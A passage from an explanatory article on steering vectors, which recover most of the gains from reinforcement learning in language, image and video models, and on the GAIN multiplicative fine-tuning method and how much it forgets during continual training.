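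For each task, they trained a teacher with reinforcement learning. They then froze the original model and trained one vector for each chosen layer to make the steered model imitate the teacher. Each vector was the same for every input and token. On most tasks, the vectors recovered more than 85% of the teacher's improvement. For example, if reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 50% to 70%, recovering 85% of the gain would mean reaching 67%.

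This shows that adding fixed vectors can produce most of the gain, but not that reinforcement learning makes the same change. Cai and colleagues trained eight sets of vectors in turn, each at right angles to all the earlier ones at every layer. On a science test, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 67.5% accuracy with the first set alone and 62.0% with the eighth. Because so many directions work, finding one is only weak evidence that reinforcement learning used it.

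When the vectors imitated teachers that hadn't come from reinforcement learning, performance dropped sharply, and in some cases the student collapsed. Full fine-tuning, LoRA and fixed vectors all did about equally well when the teacher's outputs were close to the student's, but when the outputs were far apart, full fine-tuning did best and vectors worst. Reinforcement learning may suit steering because it tends to change a model less, by making it more likely to give good answers it could already produce.

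Fixed vectors also worked poorly near the end of the model, where LoRA still did well. To find out why, Cai and colleagues added a gate that set the vector's strength from the current activation. This improved results at all four late layers they tested. Adding the same number of trainable values with the strength fixed didn't give the same improvement, so the problem was that the late vectors couldn't vary with the input. When a vector is added early, later layers can turn it into different effects on different inputs.

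Steering vectors can also be trained without a teacher model. Meral and colleagues cite work by Sinii and colleagues, who trained the vectors directly with a reward for maths and matched or nearly matched the results of full reinforcement learning.

### Image models and new faces

The most detailed comparison comes from models that make images and videos, so it is only indirect evidence about language models. These diffusion models turn random noise into a picture step by step, following a text prompt. Meral and colleagues took six image models and two video models that other researchers had improved with reinforcement learning, for example to write requested words correctly in a picture. They froze the original version of each model and trained vectors to make it reproduce the improved version's predictions.

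For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, there were 188 vectors containing about 289,000 numbers in total, compared with 18.8 million in the LoRA from reinforcement learning. The vectors differed between layers and stages of the process but were the same for every prompt. They recovered 90.0% to 96.3% of the improvement in the image models, and 89.8% and 111.9% in the two video models. Training the vectors directly with the reward did slightly better than the original reinforcement learning on both tasks tested.

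A fixed vector can help a model write different words for different prompts because the later layers combine it with the prompt. To trace this, Meral and colleagues made the image tokens read the text tokens as they were in the unmodified model. This left only 20.5% of the vectors' improvement in writing words, and 26.4% of the improvement in the model trained with reinforcement learning. Both methods therefore depend on the same route from the text tokens to the image tokens, which is better evidence that they work alike than similar scores would be.

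Even so, the trained vectors differed from the average change that fine-tuning made to the activations. For writing words, adding that average recovered only 21.5% of the improvement, compared with 94.4% for the trained vectors. The part of the trained vectors at right angles to the average kept 96% of their effect. An engineer who tried only the average, as CAA does, would have wrongly concluded that steering could reproduce little of the fine-tuning.

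The results were weaker when training taught the models something new. Meral and colleagues compared the vectors with LoRAs trained on example pictures to draw each of six fictional people. The vectors recovered 68% to 83% of the LoRAs' gain in likeness. In comparisons with publicly available LoRAs for four other subjects, they recovered 73% to 95%.

A LoRA with as few numbers as the vectors recovered more of these gains, so the vectors' small size doesn't explain the shortfall. After reinforcement learning, a LoRA of the same size had no detectable advantage over the vectors, and on one video model it did much worse than they did. Perhaps this is because a new face requires the model to combine features in a way it hadn't learned, while better lettering mostly requires it to use what it already knows. This distinction is only a matter of degree, since the vectors still recovered most of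 the likeness.

### Training gains for a new subject

Fine-tuning can also take the form of a gain. GAIN, the method in *Multiplicative Modulation for Adaptation* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), trains 46,080 multipliers for GPT-2 Large and folds them into its weights. A larger version, GAIN-FFN, also scales the inner entries of the feed-forward networks, for a total of 230,400 multipliers.

The researchers trained GPT-2 Large on eight kinds of text in turn, from medical abstracts to novels, using 200,000 tokens of each. They measured perplexity after every stage to see whether the model forgot earlier material. The table shows the change in perplexity on medical text, and negative numbers mean better predictions.

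| Method | After medical training | After all eight kinds of text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GAIN | −2.9% | −2.2% |
| LoRA | −9.8% | +22.6% |

LoRA learned more from the medical text at first, but later training more than undid the improvement, while GAIN learned less and kept most of it. The same pattern appeared in five models with up to 70 billion parameters. After all eight stages, GAIN-FFN had made predictions on the earlier kinds of text 6.6% to 12.9% better than before any training, while LoRA had made them 17.9% to 36.1% worse.

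Yao and colleagues explain this with a proof that gains keep a matrix's outputs within the space it could already produce. But this doesn't restrict the outputs if the matrix can already produce them in every direction. The earlier example's matrix, with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), can do so. It turns the input (1, 1) into (2, 0), and a gain of 2 on the input's first component changes the output to (3, 1), which points in a new direction.

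The small size of the learned changes may explain more. In GPT-2 Large, all of GAIN's multipliers were between 0.94 and 1.06. GAIN-FFN also changed the strongest directions in the weights less than LoRA did. Their overlap with the original directions was 0.91 with GAIN-FFN and 0.53 with LoRA, where 1 means no change.

The learned gains were only partly specific to the subject of the training text. When Yao and colleagues trained separate copies of GAIN-FFN on five kinds of text, the copies shared 20% to 40% of the variation in their multipliers. Keeping only this shared part preserved 81% of the benefit to other kinds of text. Training on medical abstracts therefore partly corrected how strongly the model used its existing features in general, which is close to what an engineer does by setting a gain by hand.

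Lower perplexity doesn't show that the model learned new medical facts, since perplexity also falls when the model gets better at predicting the vocabulary and phrasing of abstracts. GAIN raised accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, by 4.3 percentage points, but it may have done so by helping the model use knowledge it already had. Testing whether gains can add knowledge would require facts the model couldn't have seen before, such as details about the invented authors in Zare Zade and colleagues' study.
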